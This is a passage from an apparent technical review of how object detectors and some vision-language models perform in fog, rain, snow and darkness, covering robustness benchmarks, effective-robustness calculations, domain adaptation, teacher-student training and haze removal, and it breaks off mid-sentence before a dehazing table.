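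Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can also stay confident when they are wrong. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tests five small models in artificial fog, on objects already marked with a box. At a visibility of about 2 m, four of the models did no better than chance, yet their average internal confidence was between 0.68 and 0.84. The paper estimates that ImageNet-C's fog corresponds to visibilities of 55 to 110 m, which barely affected these models.

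Comparing a detector with a vision-language model can show that the detector has missed usable information. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered scenes with a single person and tested whether models could tell if anyone was visible. For the night scenes, the reference answers came from people who judged a sample of the images and software that extended their judgements to the rest. At 23 m, the detector YOLO11x was right 50.3% of the time and the small vision-language model Gemma 3n E2B 88.9%. Some models may have scored well by nearly always answering yes, since most of the images seem to contain a visible person. But Gemma 3n also beat YOLO11x, by 72.1 to 43.0, on a measure that gives equal weight to yes and no answers.

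### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Detectors usually miss small and distant objects first. Backbones typically shrink an image's width and height by a factor of 8 to 32 before the head uses it, so an object 32 pixels wide spans only one to four cells. A little noise or one raindrop can spoil all of them. When Halder and colleagues tested detectors on images with rendered rain, most could still find large objects that faced the camera.

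Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, compared 21 properties of pedestrians and images. They trained six models on a synthetic street dataset and five of those six on CityPersons as well, a set of real photographs from Cityscapes, and counted only pedestrians within 50 m. They called a property a limiting factor if recall changed with it and the change didn't simply follow how common each value of the property was in the dataset.

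Nine properties qualified, and occlusion had the strongest effect. The others were distance, height in pixels, crowding, fog, wet ground, and edge strength in the whole picture, along the pedestrian's outline and in the background. Fog and wet ground came only from the synthetic data. Brightness and contrast did not qualify.

The result for contrast seems to contradict the evidence from fog, but this may be because of how Bayzidi and colleagues defined contrast. They measured a pedestrian's contrast as the spread of brightness values inside the pedestrian's box, and contrast with the background as the difference between that spread and the spread in the surroundings. An evenly dark coat against an evenly bright wall would score close to zero on the second measure, although it is easy to see. Edge strength along the outline is closer to the usual meaning of contrast, and it did qualify, but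 its overall correlation with recall was low and the researchers accepted it after inspecting the graphs.

These results are all correlations, and several of the properties vary together. A distant pedestrian also looks small and is more likely to stand behind something, and the study did not hold the other properties constant when estimating each effect. The brightness finding is especially hard to apply to night driving because CityPersons contains only daytime scenes. Bayzidi and colleagues advise against ruling out the rejected properties until someone repeats the test with more balanced training data.

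## Whether newer and larger detectors fail less

Newer detectors usually score higher than older ones in fog, rain or darkness. They also score higher on clear images, so their higher scores in bad conditions don't show that they lose less accuracy there.

### Effective robustness

To tell these apart, researchers estimate how well a detector should do on difficult images, given its score on ordinary ones. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, compared the scores of 11 older detectors on COCO with their scores on a harder test set. They fitted a line with a slope of 0.45, so each extra point on COCO usually brought 0.45 of a point on the harder set. Effective robustness (ER) is how far a detector lies above that line:

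ER = mAP(COCO-O) − 0.45 × mAP(COCO)

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, so its ER is 16.4 − 16.8 = −0.4. The transformer DETR scores 42.0 and 17.1, so its ER is 17.1 − 18.9 = −1.8. DETR does better on both test sets, but it leads by only 0.7 points on COCO-O, compared with the roughly 2.1 points expected from its 4.6-point lead on COCO.

The formula has no constant term, so ER is positive exactly when a detector's COCO-O score is more than 45% of its COCO score. That percentage applies only to COCO-O, so researchers would have to fit a new line to scores on foggy driving photographs to use ER there.

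### What helped in 2023

COCO-O has 6,782 images from web searches, with boxes for COCO's 80 classes. Only one of its six domains, with 961 images, shows bad weather (rain, snow and fog). The others are paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects such as toys and origami. Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors. The table lists some of them and the share of its COCO score that each kept on the weather images.

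| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | ER | Weather | Share kept in weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 | 25.1 | 67% |
| Same, with a Cascade head | 40.3 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 69% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.4 | 30.3 | 77% |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.9 | 34.2 | 80% |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 | 37.8 | 83% |
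| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 | 30.0 | 71% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.5 | 30.2 | 68% |

Changing the backbone helped far more than changing the head, as in the 2019 corruption benchmark. Changing the neck, which combines features of different sizes before they reach the head, also made little difference, and one elaborate neck design lowered ER to −2.0.

In tests by Mao and colleagues, both versions of DETR, a detection transformer, kept slightly more of their score in bad weather than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. The weather results therefore do not support their conclusion that detection transformers generalise worst. DETR fell behind mainly on cartoons, sketches and handmade objects.

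More varied training data also helped. Pre-training the backbone on a larger version of ImageNet raised Faster R-CNN's COCO score by only 1.5 points but its weather score by 5.0. Faster R-CNN trained with Michaelis and colleagues' repainted photographs scored 20.4 on COCO-O, four points more than the ordinary version, but lost 1.3 points on COCO. Pre-training with SwAV, which uses no labels, raised the COCO score but lowered the COCO-O score. Training for longer did not consistently improve ER.

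The best detector in 2023 was EVA, which has about a billion parameters and was trained on a very large image collection. No detector trained only on the standard data exceeded an effective robustness (ER) of 7.9. Mao and colleagues caution that the large models may have been trained on similar drawings or weather photographs.

### COCO-O scores since 2025

Recent detectors score far higher. This table combines results from *SAM 3* (2025) and *DINOv3* (2025). The ER values for the three detectors that take text prompts are calculated from their scores.

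| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T, text prompts | 45.7 | 35.3 | +14.7 |
| LLMDet-L, text prompts | 55.6 | 49.8 | +24.8 |
| SAM 3, text prompts | 56.4 | 55.7 | +30.3 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 65.4 | 63.7 | +34.3 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 | +36.8 |

DINOv3 is a backbone with seven billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Its makers left it unchanged and trained a small detector on top. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) raised the detector's COCO-O score from 66.3 to 66.5 by running a few of DINOv3's layers repeatedly, which nearly doubled the computing time.

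A detector that scores higher on COCO-O than on COCO has learned to recognise objects in drawings and crafts. These results are weaker evidence about weather, because the published averages combine the weather images with the rest. The COCO-O images may also contain easier objects, as the foggy photographs in ACDC do.

The corrupted versions of COCO are better evidence because the objects stay the same. Chen and colleagues report that DINOv3 averages 54.9 on COCO-C, 10.7 points below its clean score, or 84% of it. In the 2019 tests, every version of Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points, however strong its backbone. DINOv3 loses less in both absolute and relative terms, although its training images may have included similar corruptions.

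Artificial fog lowers DINOv3's segmentation score on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, only from 62.6 to 61.4. The score falls to 58.5 in snow, 53.7 in frost and 42.4 under zoom blur. The artificial fog is a simple overlay that ignores distance, so distant objects in real fog could be much harder to segment.

The detector built on DINOv3 takes 2.73 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. A car at 50 km/h travels about 38 m in that time, so the detector that achieved these scores is too slow to use in a car in this form.

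Not all newer detectors share the improvement. *ContextShift* (2026) tested five modern detectors, and each lost about half of its score on COCO-O. The detectors differed much more when the context around objects changed, with missed detections per image rising by between 23.5% and 71.8%.

Further training can also make a detector less robust. In the *SAM 3* comparison, the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 scored 38.2 on COCO and 42.4 on COCO-O. A version partly trained on LVIS, which relabels COCO's photographs with more classes, scored 46.1 on COCO but 23.9 on COCO-O. Choosing between them by COCO score alone would favor the version that does much worse on unfamiliar images.

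### Where open-vocabulary detectors lose the signal

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) examined why open-vocabulary detectors fail on degraded images. It tested 45 versions of six detectors: RegionCLIP, GLIP, FIBER, MM-Grounding-DINO, GLEE and YOLO-World. The main tests used COCO, LVIS and ODinW-13, a set of 13 small datasets.

To choose realistic distortions, the researchers first looked at GLIP's features for BDD100K photographs. Cloudy and overcast photographs formed separate clusters, while rainy and snowy ones mixed with the rest. The researchers then tuned artificial air turbulence to imitate the separation and motion blur to imitate the mixing. They also used pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again. These distortions are only loosely linked to real weather, because BDD100K has no clear-weather copy of each scene and the clusters may reflect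 different streets or skies.

The table shows results on pixelated COCO images for detectors with different backbones.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Pixelated mAP | Points lost | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-L | Convolutional | 45.4 | 10.1 | 35 | 22% |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 20 | 56% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 17 | 67% |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 28.4 | 27 | 52% |
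| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 | 19 | 69% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 9 | 85% |

The three GLEE models share a design and training data, so their scores probably fall by different amounts because of their backbones. Larger backbones helped more with some distortions than with others. Under turbulence, GLEE-Plus kept 54% of its score and GLEE-Pro 52%, while GLEE-Lite kept 27%.

Across all versions, relative performance rose with the size of the detector (r = 0.68 to 0.78 on COCO) and only weakly with the amount of pre-training data (r = 0.35 to 0.42). Pathak and colleagues suspect that a backbone's depth matters more than its parameter count, because Swin-L and EVA-02 both have 24 blocks and often perform alike. Pixelation is an exception, and two backbones are too few to separate the effect of depth from that of other differences.

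They then compared the features of clean and heavily pixelated images at successive layers by projecting them into two dimensions. The two kinds of image formed separate groups in the early layers of the backbone. The groups overlapped more in deeper layers, and strongly after the step that combines features at several scales with the text prompt. Pathak and colleagues conclude that noise does most of its harm in the early layers and that exchanging information between layers helps to repair it.

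The maps are only indirect evidence for this. Early layers represent fine detail, so pixelation should change them most even if the detector can still find the objects. Overlap in later layers doesn't prove recovery, because a layer that discarded all information about the objects would also make clean and damaged images look alike.

Adding phrases about low resolution to the prompts hardly changed the results. The contents of the images mattered much more. Detectors coped well with large objects and with images that contained fewer than three objects. This helps to explain why they kept about 60% of their score on strongly pixelated ODinW-13 images, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. About 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are small, compared with 42% in COCO. Testing a detector on ODinW-13 alone would therefore make it look more robust than it is on a crowded street.

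### A small addition to the backbone

Pathak and colleagues used these findings to modify GLIP-T. They added a small grid of trainable values to the features at each backbone layer, and a block that lets the layers exchange information. They trained only these parts, using BDD100K. The new parts have 2.4 million parameters, about 1% of the number in the whole detector.

| What they trained | BDD100K (AP50) | DAWN | Foggy Cityscapes | COCO |
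|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.4 | 33.8 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Whole detector | 66.4 | 36.0 | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| Added parts only | 55.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 33.4 |

The added parts matched full training on DAWN and beat it on Foggy Cityscapes, although neither dataset was used in training. They also preserved much more of GLIP's general ability, as the COCO column shows.

It is less clear that the change made GLIP more robust to weather. On BDD100K, the score rose by 23.8 points overall, 24.9 in snow, 24.4 in rain and 18.9 in fog, so the detector improved about as much in general as in bad weather. GLIP had rarely seen some of the driving classes before, and learning them would raise the scores in all conditions. On DAWN, the score rose by 1.4 points in fog, 0.8 in rain and 1.3 in snow, but fell by 0.3 in sandstorms. On the simulated drives of Virtual KITTI 2, the score rose by 9.0 points overall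 but by only 1.7 in fog and 1.6 in rain. The Foggy Cityscapes score rose by 6.8 points, but there is no score on the same streets without fog for comparison.

Similarly, the training method in *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) substantially raised the scores of open-vocabulary detectors on images with altered noise, contrast, colour and lighting, but their scores still fell by about the same percentage from clean images to altered ones as they did without the method.

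### Multimodal models as detectors

General multimodal models, including vision-language models, can also return bounding boxes. *SAM 3* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, scored 33.7 on ODinW-13 without extra training, compared with 49.7 for Grounding DINO-T and 61.0 for SAM 3. ODinW-13 contains mostly ordinary images, and newer multimodal models may do much better.

Little evidence exists on how well multimodal models place boxes in fog, rain or darkness. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes corruption tests that include visual question answering, which doesn't require boxes. In the simulated night scenes of Yee and colleagues, Gemma 3n was better than YOLO11x at identifying whether a person was visible, but a braking system also needs the person's location.

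### The weakest fog that changes the answer

Pettersen and Zhu instead measured robustness by increasing the strength of an artificial condition in steps of 2.5% until the detector named a different class or its box no longer overlapped the original box enough. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the strength at that point, averaged over all test images. A higher AFFC means that the detector tolerated a stronger effect.

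One study tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO. One of the detectors came from Detectron2, a software library that includes versions of Faster R-CNN.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.590 | 0.542 |
| Rain | 0.621 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
| Snow | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.125 |
| Shadow | 0.512 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.104 |
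| Sun flare | 0.844 | 0.527 | 0.504 | 0.545 |
| Brightening | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Darkening | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.435 | 0.430 | 0.396 |

Faster R-CNN scores highest in every condition. The newer YOLOv11s scores only half a percentage point higher than YOLOv5s on average, and it does worse in snow and shadow. Results vary so much between images that this small gap is not evidence that the newer model is better.

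The measure has a serious weakness for road safety because it follows only the object that the detector recognises best in each image, which is often large and close. A detector could miss every pedestrian in the background and still get a high AFFC as long as it found the nearest car. The test could also record a failure when the detector still found both of two cars, if fog changed which one had the higher score.

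The percentages also don't correspond to measured weather. Pettersen and Zhu note that every detector's confidence dropped sharply at the mildest snow setting and then gradually recovered, which suggests a fault in the snow software. Because AFFC stops at the first failure, that fault alone could explain the low snow scores. Pettersen and Zhu also suggest treating Faster R-CNN's fog value of 70% as a limit above which the detector is unsafe. But 70% is the average point of failure, so the detector had already failed on many images in thinner fog.

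### Why the rankings disagree

Other tests only partly confirm that Faster R-CNN is the most robust. Faster R-CNN did better than YOLOv3 in the Ingolstadt fog hall. On ACDC, it kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, but YOLO11m scored higher in every condition. When Li, Cao and colleagues applied combined conditions to KITTI, YOLO11s met the required score in many more settings than Faster R-CNN, but fell below it in fog with low light.

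Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. A ratio favours a detector with a modest clear-weather score, a fixed requirement favours a detector with a high one, and AFFC is based on only one object. Training data, image sizes and confidence thresholds also affect the ranking, so a result for one YOLO model may not hold for the whole family.

The strongest sign of a real difference is a reversal, in which the detector that does worse on clear images does better on bad ones. Mahin and colleagues' results seem to show one. Faster R-CNN trails the small YOLOv8n by 4.3 points in clear weather but leads it by 2.7 in rain, 0.9 in snow and 2.2 at night. Most of that reversal comes from the few buses and trucks. On cars and people alone, Faster R-CNN trails by 2.9 points in clear weather, 0.9 in rain and 1.9 in snow, and leads by 0.2 at night.

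In that study, using a newer YOLO version or a larger YOLO model changed the share kept by no more than about two percentage points. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, also found that larger models were not consistently more robust to new places and lighting. The ranking of detectors changed with the conditions.

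## Training and adapting detectors on adverse images

Engineers can also train a detector on images of the conditions in which it fails. They can label adverse images by hand, add artificial weather to clear images that are already labeled, or train the detector on unlabeled adverse images.

### Mixing labelled conditions

On BDD100K, the labelled night photographs in Yu and colleagues' random mixture helped only a little after dark and cost 1.1 points by day.

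In an experiment on ACDC, Shapiro and colleagues trained detectors on clear photographs plus photographs of one adverse condition, which gives some idea of how far such training carries over to other conditions. At night, the detectors trained on fog, rain or snow scored about three points lower than the one trained on night photographs. The benefit spread more widely in daytime weather. The detectors trained on rain or snow scored over six points higher in fog than the one trained on fog, though with only about 100 test pictures this may be chance. Training on all the conditions gave the best score in each of them with no loss on clear photographs, but that detector was also trained on more pictures.

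In *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors*, Yue (2023) tested whether detectors being trained on corrupted images should also train on clean ones. Yue further trained seven detectors on corrupted COCO images on which they had failed, with or without the clean originals. Yue did this for each of 15 types of corruption and tested each detector on the type it had trained on.

Training on corrupted pictures alone and training on a mix of clean and corrupted pictures both raised scores by about 10%. The mix helped under every corruption, while corrupted pictures alone did not help with zoom blur. DETR lost 41% of its score on clean pictures after training only on zoom-blurred ones. Such catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network learns something new, is common. Including clean pictures in the training set slowed this loss but did not stop it.

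Training longer on clear images does not replace training on adverse ones. In Yue's comparison of dozens of detectors, those trained longer tended to lose more performance under corruption, which supports what Rothmeier and Huber suspected from their fog hall tests.

### Artificial weather in the training set

Adding weather to existing photographs in software costs far less than labelling new ones, but training on the altered images often improves detection in real conditions only slightly, as with rendered rain and AegisBench's artificial darkness.

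Nguyen and Le compared RT-DETR trained on Pascal VOC photographs with artificial fog to a version that appears to have been trained only on clear photographs. Training on fog raised AP from 73.2 to 76.1 on artificially foggy pictures, but only from 41.6 to 41.7 on the real hazy photographs of RTTS. The older YOLOv3 gained more on RTTS, from 28.8 to 30.8, according to figures collected by Taylor and colleagues.

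Nguyen and Le also used a harder collection of pictures of severe fog, rain and snow, most of it artificial. Training on such pictures raised RT-DETR's AP from 3.8 to 8.2. Some of that gain may come from the larger training set, which has 15,000 pictures, compared with 6,532 in the matching clear set.

Premakumara and colleagues report much larger gains in real darkness. They darkened up to 70% of the COCO training images and tested four detectors on ExDark's dark photographs.

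| Detector | ExDark, no darkened images | ExDark, 70% darkened | COCO, no darkened images | COCO, 70% darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 51.9 | 76.5 | 73.6 | 77.9 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 48.3 | 66.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 |
| YOLOv4 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 32.5 | 56.7 | 64.5 | 69.5 |

These gains probably overstate the value of darkened images. The detectors not trained on darkened images score exactly the same on COCO as the pre-trained models, so they apparently received no further training. The detectors trained on darkened images also improved on ordinary COCO images, even though most of their new training images were dark, so some of the gains may come from the extra training.

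Image alterations that don't imitate weather can also help. In *Align and Distill*, Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on clear Cityscapes images with random changes in size and colour and some patches erased, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. Together these steps raised its AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes by 7.2 points without any foggy training images.

### Pictures from image generators

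Image generators can add effects that most renderers leave out, such as wet roads and settled snow. When an image editor changes the weather in an existing photograph, the original bounding boxes still apply unless the edit moves or adds objects. A fully generated scene comes without boxes, so someone has to add them. *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists WEDGE, a 2023 driving dataset that consists of pictures generated by vision-language models and covers many kinds of weather.

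Networks that repaint photographs have produced useful training images, at least for artificial test conditions. Such images greatly improved da Silva and Camargo's detector on repainted fog, but the same network had repainted both the training and test pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Autonomous Driving under Foggy Weather*, used the network CycleGAN to add fog to Cityscapes photographs. Training on these images raised Faster R-CNN's mAP50 on Foggy Cityscapes from 23.4 to 32.8, compared with 45.6 from training on labelled Foggy Cityscapes pictures.

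In a pilot test by Yue, repainting clean pictures in the style of a detector's failures worked no better than training on the failures themselves and took about 30 times as much computing time. The gain from repainting can also be modest on real weather, as it was with Tremblay and colleagues' repainted rainy streets.

### Hiding the weather from a classifier

Domain adaptation trains a detector on labelled photographs from one condition, called the source, and unlabelled photographs from another, called the target. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, presented a method called DA Faster R-CNN, which makes the features of clear and foggy images hard to tell apart.

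1. Each training step uses one clear image with boxes and one foggy image without. The backbone turns both into features, and the detector learns from the clear image's boxes in the usual way.
2. A small network, the domain classifier, examines each position in the feature grid and estimates the probability p that it comes from a foggy image. Each position covers a patch of the picture, so one image supplies many examples.
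3. The classifier learns to reduce its error, while the backbone learns to increase it. A gradient reversal layer does this by flipping the sign of the correction that passes from the classifier back to the backbone.
4. Another classifier does the same for the features of each region that might hold an object. The foggy image has no labelled boxes, so the detector's own proposed regions take their place.
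5. A consistency penalty applies when the estimate for a region differs from the average estimate for the whole image. It is meant to stop the detector from proposing regions differently in fog.
6. After training, engineers remove the classifiers, so the finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

The classifier's loss is −ln(p) for a foggy patch and −ln(1 − p) for a clear one. If it gives a foggy patch a p of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11. If the features contain no trace of the weather, its best answer is 0.5 every time, with a loss of 0.69. The total training loss is

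L = L(detection) + 0.1 × [L(image) + L(region) + L(consistency)]

with the sign of the two classifier terms reversed for the backbone.

The theory behind the method defines the distance between the two conditions as

d = 2 × (1 − min[e(clear) + e(foggy)])

where e is the share of samples that a domain classifier gets wrong, and the minimum is over all the classifiers considered. The distance is 2 if the best classifier makes no mistakes and 0 if it is wrong half of the time on each condition. A distance of 0 doesn't guarantee correct detection, however. The features of foggy buses could match those of clear trucks, and the classifier would not notice.

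The table shows what each part contributed on Foggy Cityscapes.

| Parts added to Faster R-CNN | mAP50 | Car AP50 | Person AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 27.1 | 17.8 |
| Image classifier | 25.7 | 39.0 | 22.9 |
| Region classifier | 26.3 | 38.6 | 23.6 |
| Both classifiers | 26.6 | 39.1 | 24.2 |
| Both, with the consistency penalty | 27.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 |

Either classifier alone provides most of the gain. The method also helps with differences between datasets other than weather. When Chen and colleagues adapted a detector from KITTI to Cityscapes, both mainly clear-weather datasets, its AP50 for cars rose from 30.2 to 38.5.

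### From 23.4 to 42.3

Li, Xu and colleagues kept the two classifiers but strengthened the reversed correction for images whose weather the classifier recognised easily. They also made artificially rainy copies of the clear images and trained the network to place features from clear images closer to those from foggy images than to those from rainy ones. Their detector's score rose from 23.4 to 42.3 in the densest fog of Foggy Cityscapes, close to the 45.6 of the detector trained with labelled foggy images.

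Most of that rise comes from the older ideas, since the detector already reached 38.4 with only the two classifiers and ordinary gradient reversal. The paper also lists DA Faster R-CNN at 41.0, compared with 27.6 in the original work. The difference probably comes from the backbone and training settings. The additions are also sensitive to tuning. Lowering the limit on the strengthened correction from 30 to 10 cut the score from 42.3 to 38.8.

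The remaining gap to full supervision is small partly because of one class, trains. The adapted detector scored 48.7 on trains and the fully supervised one 34.2, probably because there were few trains. Without that class, the averages are 41.4 and 47.3, so the gap grows from 3.3 to 5.9 points. For cars and people it is about ten points.

### Teacher and student

Most later methods use one copy of the detector to label foggy images for another. In the usual procedure, as Kay and colleagues describe it, the detector first trains on labelled clear images and is then copied to make a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts boxes on a foggy image that has been only slightly altered. Boxes with a confidence above a threshold such as 0.8 become pseudo-labels, which are treated as if a person had drawn them.

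The student sees the same foggy image with strong colour changes and missing patches, and learns to reproduce the teacher's boxes. It also keeps training on labelled clear images. The teacher doesn't learn from the images directly. After each step, the software updates its weights as

teacher = α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

With α close to 1, the teacher changes slowly and averages out the student's fluctuations. After training, engineers keep only the teacher.

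The main danger is that the teacher misses an object in fog, so the student learns to treat that object as background and its weights pass the mistake back to the teacher. Kay and colleagues' own method uses the teacher's scores without a threshold, but this raised AP50 only from 63.7 to 64.0.

The strong changes to the student's images matter much more. With only flips and resizing, teacher-student training scored 52.6, worse than the 59.1 of an unadapted detector. Adding colour changes and erased patches raised the teacher-student score to 63.1. Leaving out the labelled clear images lowered the score from 64.5 to 59.3.

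Kay and colleagues also compared teacher-student training with adversarial classifiers on the same detector. Classifiers alone raised the score from 59.1 to 61.7, and teacher-student training alone raised it to 63.7. Using both gave 63.9, only 0.2 points more than teacher-student training alone.

### The best score depends on the starting detector

The table shows mAP50 on Foggy Cityscapes before and after adaptation.

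| Work | Detector or backbone | Clear images only | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | Faster R-CNN | 18.8 | 27.6 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Kay and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-50, pre-trained on COCO | 59.1 | 64.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | VGG16 | 38.7 | 57.6 |
| *FogTTA*, 2026 | RF-DETR | 56.1 | 57.6 |

The highest score in the table is from 2024, largely because its detector had already been trained on COCO. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result among the Faster R-CNN methods it compares. *FogTTA* (2026) describes a transformer detector that keeps adapting while it processes foggy images, but the adaptation added only 1.5 points because the detector was already good without it.

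The scores are not strictly comparable. Li, Xu and colleagues tested only on the densest fog, as did *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization* (2026), while Kay and Zhang included all three fog levels.

Kay and colleagues argue that many papers overstate the benefit of adaptation because they compare the adapted detector with a weakly trained one. The adapted detector is trained with strong image augmentation and weight averaging and the comparison detector is not, although neither technique needs foggy images. When Kay and colleagues gave both detectors the same training, several published methods did worse than no adaptation on at least one task. Their own method came within 0.4 points of full supervision on Foggy Cityscapes, but the other five methods closed less than half of the gap between no adaptation and full supervision.

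Adaptation also helps less when the detector has a stronger backbone. A detector with a transformer backbone, trained only on clear images, beat every adapted ResNet-50 detector. With that backbone, only two of the six adaptation methods still improved on ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues report similar results. Their teacher uses DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with an added module that supplies fine local texture. Trained on labelled clear-weather Cityscapes images, it scored 61.3 on Foggy Cityscapes without adaptation. A smaller student that learned from the teacher's pseudo-labels scored 57.6, so adaptation passed on much, but not all, of the larger network's ability.

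### What scores on artificial fog say about real fog

Adaptation is unusually easy on Foggy Cityscapes because the clear and foggy training images show the same streets, cars and pedestrians. The unlabelled foggy images are the labelled clear ones with fog added. In real fog, the traffic and the visible objects change as well. Part of Li, Xu and colleagues' method compares objects with their own foggy copies, and they have to drop this comparison for datasets without matching images.

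Zhang and colleagues also adapted detectors from Cityscapes to the real photographs of ACDC. They compared their student with Adaptive Teacher, a 2022 method that combines a teacher with an adversarial classifier, and with DINO Teacher, a 2025 method whose teacher uses a larger DINOv2 model. The table gives mAP50. The last row shows their own teacher, which they trained only on clear images.

| Method | Foggy Cityscapes | ACDC fog | ACDC night | ACDC rain | ACDC snow |
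|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Teacher | 50.9 | 62.2 | 29.5 | 37.7 | 55.2 |
| DINO Teacher | 53.2 | 62.0 | 33.3 | 33.4 | 49.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, student | 57.6 | 66.0 | 35.2 | 42.9 | 55.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, teacher | 61.3 | 70.5 | 38.7 | 48.2 | 60.5 |

The student beats both older methods in artificial and real fog, so the benchmark has some value as a guide, though it is less reliable when methods score closer together. DINO Teacher leads Adaptive Teacher by 2.3 points in artificial fog, but the two are level in real fog, and DINO Teacher trails by 4 to 6 points in rain and snow.

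The comparison doesn't include an unadapted student, so it doesn't show how much adaptation helped on ACDC. Rare classes also heavily affect the results. In rain, the student leads DINO Teacher by 9.5 points, and about 6.5 of these come from riders and trucks. One version of the student scored 100 on buses in fog, which suggests there were very few of them.

Training settings are also hard to choose outside the benchmark. Kay and colleagues point out that the settings for all published methods, including their own, were chosen using labelled target images, which are supposed to be unavailable, so they regard the published scores as an upper bound. Taylor and colleagues add that such papers usually report mAP but not how many objects the detector misses at the threshold a car would use.

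### FR-DETR, a detector designed for bad weather

Nguyen and Le changed both the detector and its training images. Their FR-DETR is RT-DETR with two added modules that work on features instead of pixels.

The frequency module separates each feature map into fine detail and coarse structure, using cut-off points that a small network sets for each image. Fine detail helps to locate edges, so the module uses it to determine which positions to emphasise. It uses coarse structure, which helps to identify objects, to determine which kinds of feature to emphasise.

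RT-DETR refines its boxes in several stages. After a stage, the focus module takes the ten most confident predictions, marks a soft-edged spot around the centre of each box, and strengthens the features there before the next stage. This could help the detector with faint objects it has already tentatively detected, but not with objects that have no early prediction.

Nguyen and Le removed parts of the design to measure their effect in artificial fog.

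| Version | AP, artificial fog |
|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 76.1 |
| With the frequency module | 77.0 |
| With the focus module | 76.9 |
| With both, but no marked spots | 77.3 |
| With both (FR-DETR) | 77.9 |

Each part adds less than a point. Learning the cut-offs during training instead of fixing them improved the frequency module by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Nguyen and Le give a single score for each version, so differences this small may be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

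AP also rose on real haze, from 41.7 to 43.5 on RTTS, a much larger gain than RT-DETR got there from training on artificial fog. On the severe mixed weather, AP rose from 8.2 to 10.8, with improvements in fog, rain and snow, but both scores are very low.

The modules reduce the speed from 54 to 32 images per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. They also help less with a larger backbone, where FR-DETR beat RT-DETR by 1.1 points on the severe weather instead of 2.6. The larger RT-DETR scored 11.6 without either module, more than FR-DETR with the smaller backbone.

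## Cleaning the image or changing the confidence threshold

Engineers can also leave the detector largely unchanged and either clean the image before the detector receives it or lower the confidence threshold so that the car keeps detections with lower confidence scores.

### Running the fog equation backwards

Many haze removers solve the fog equation for the clear image. If I is a pixel's brightness in fog, A the brightness of the fog and t the transmission, the clear brightness is

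J = A + (I − A) / t

At 100 m in fog with β = 0.02 per metre, t is 0.14, so the software stretches the remaining contrast about sevenfold. This amplifies the noise equally, but it can still help a detector if the new brightness values are closer to those in its training images. The software must also estimate A and t from a single photograph, and errors in either distort the result.

Researchers long judged haze removal by how closely the output matched a clear original. Li, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking Single Image Dehazing and Beyond*, added detection as a test. Their RESIDE collection includes RTTS, a set of 4,322 real hazy photographs from the web, mostly of traffic. RTTS has 41,203 boxes around people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. The team left out 11,606 difficult boxes when scoring. They ran four detectors on the photographs before and after cleaning them with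 nine haze removers. The table gives mAP on RTTS for five of the nine removers. It also gives the structural similarity between each remover's output and the clear originals, measured on a separate set of artificially hazy indoor images.

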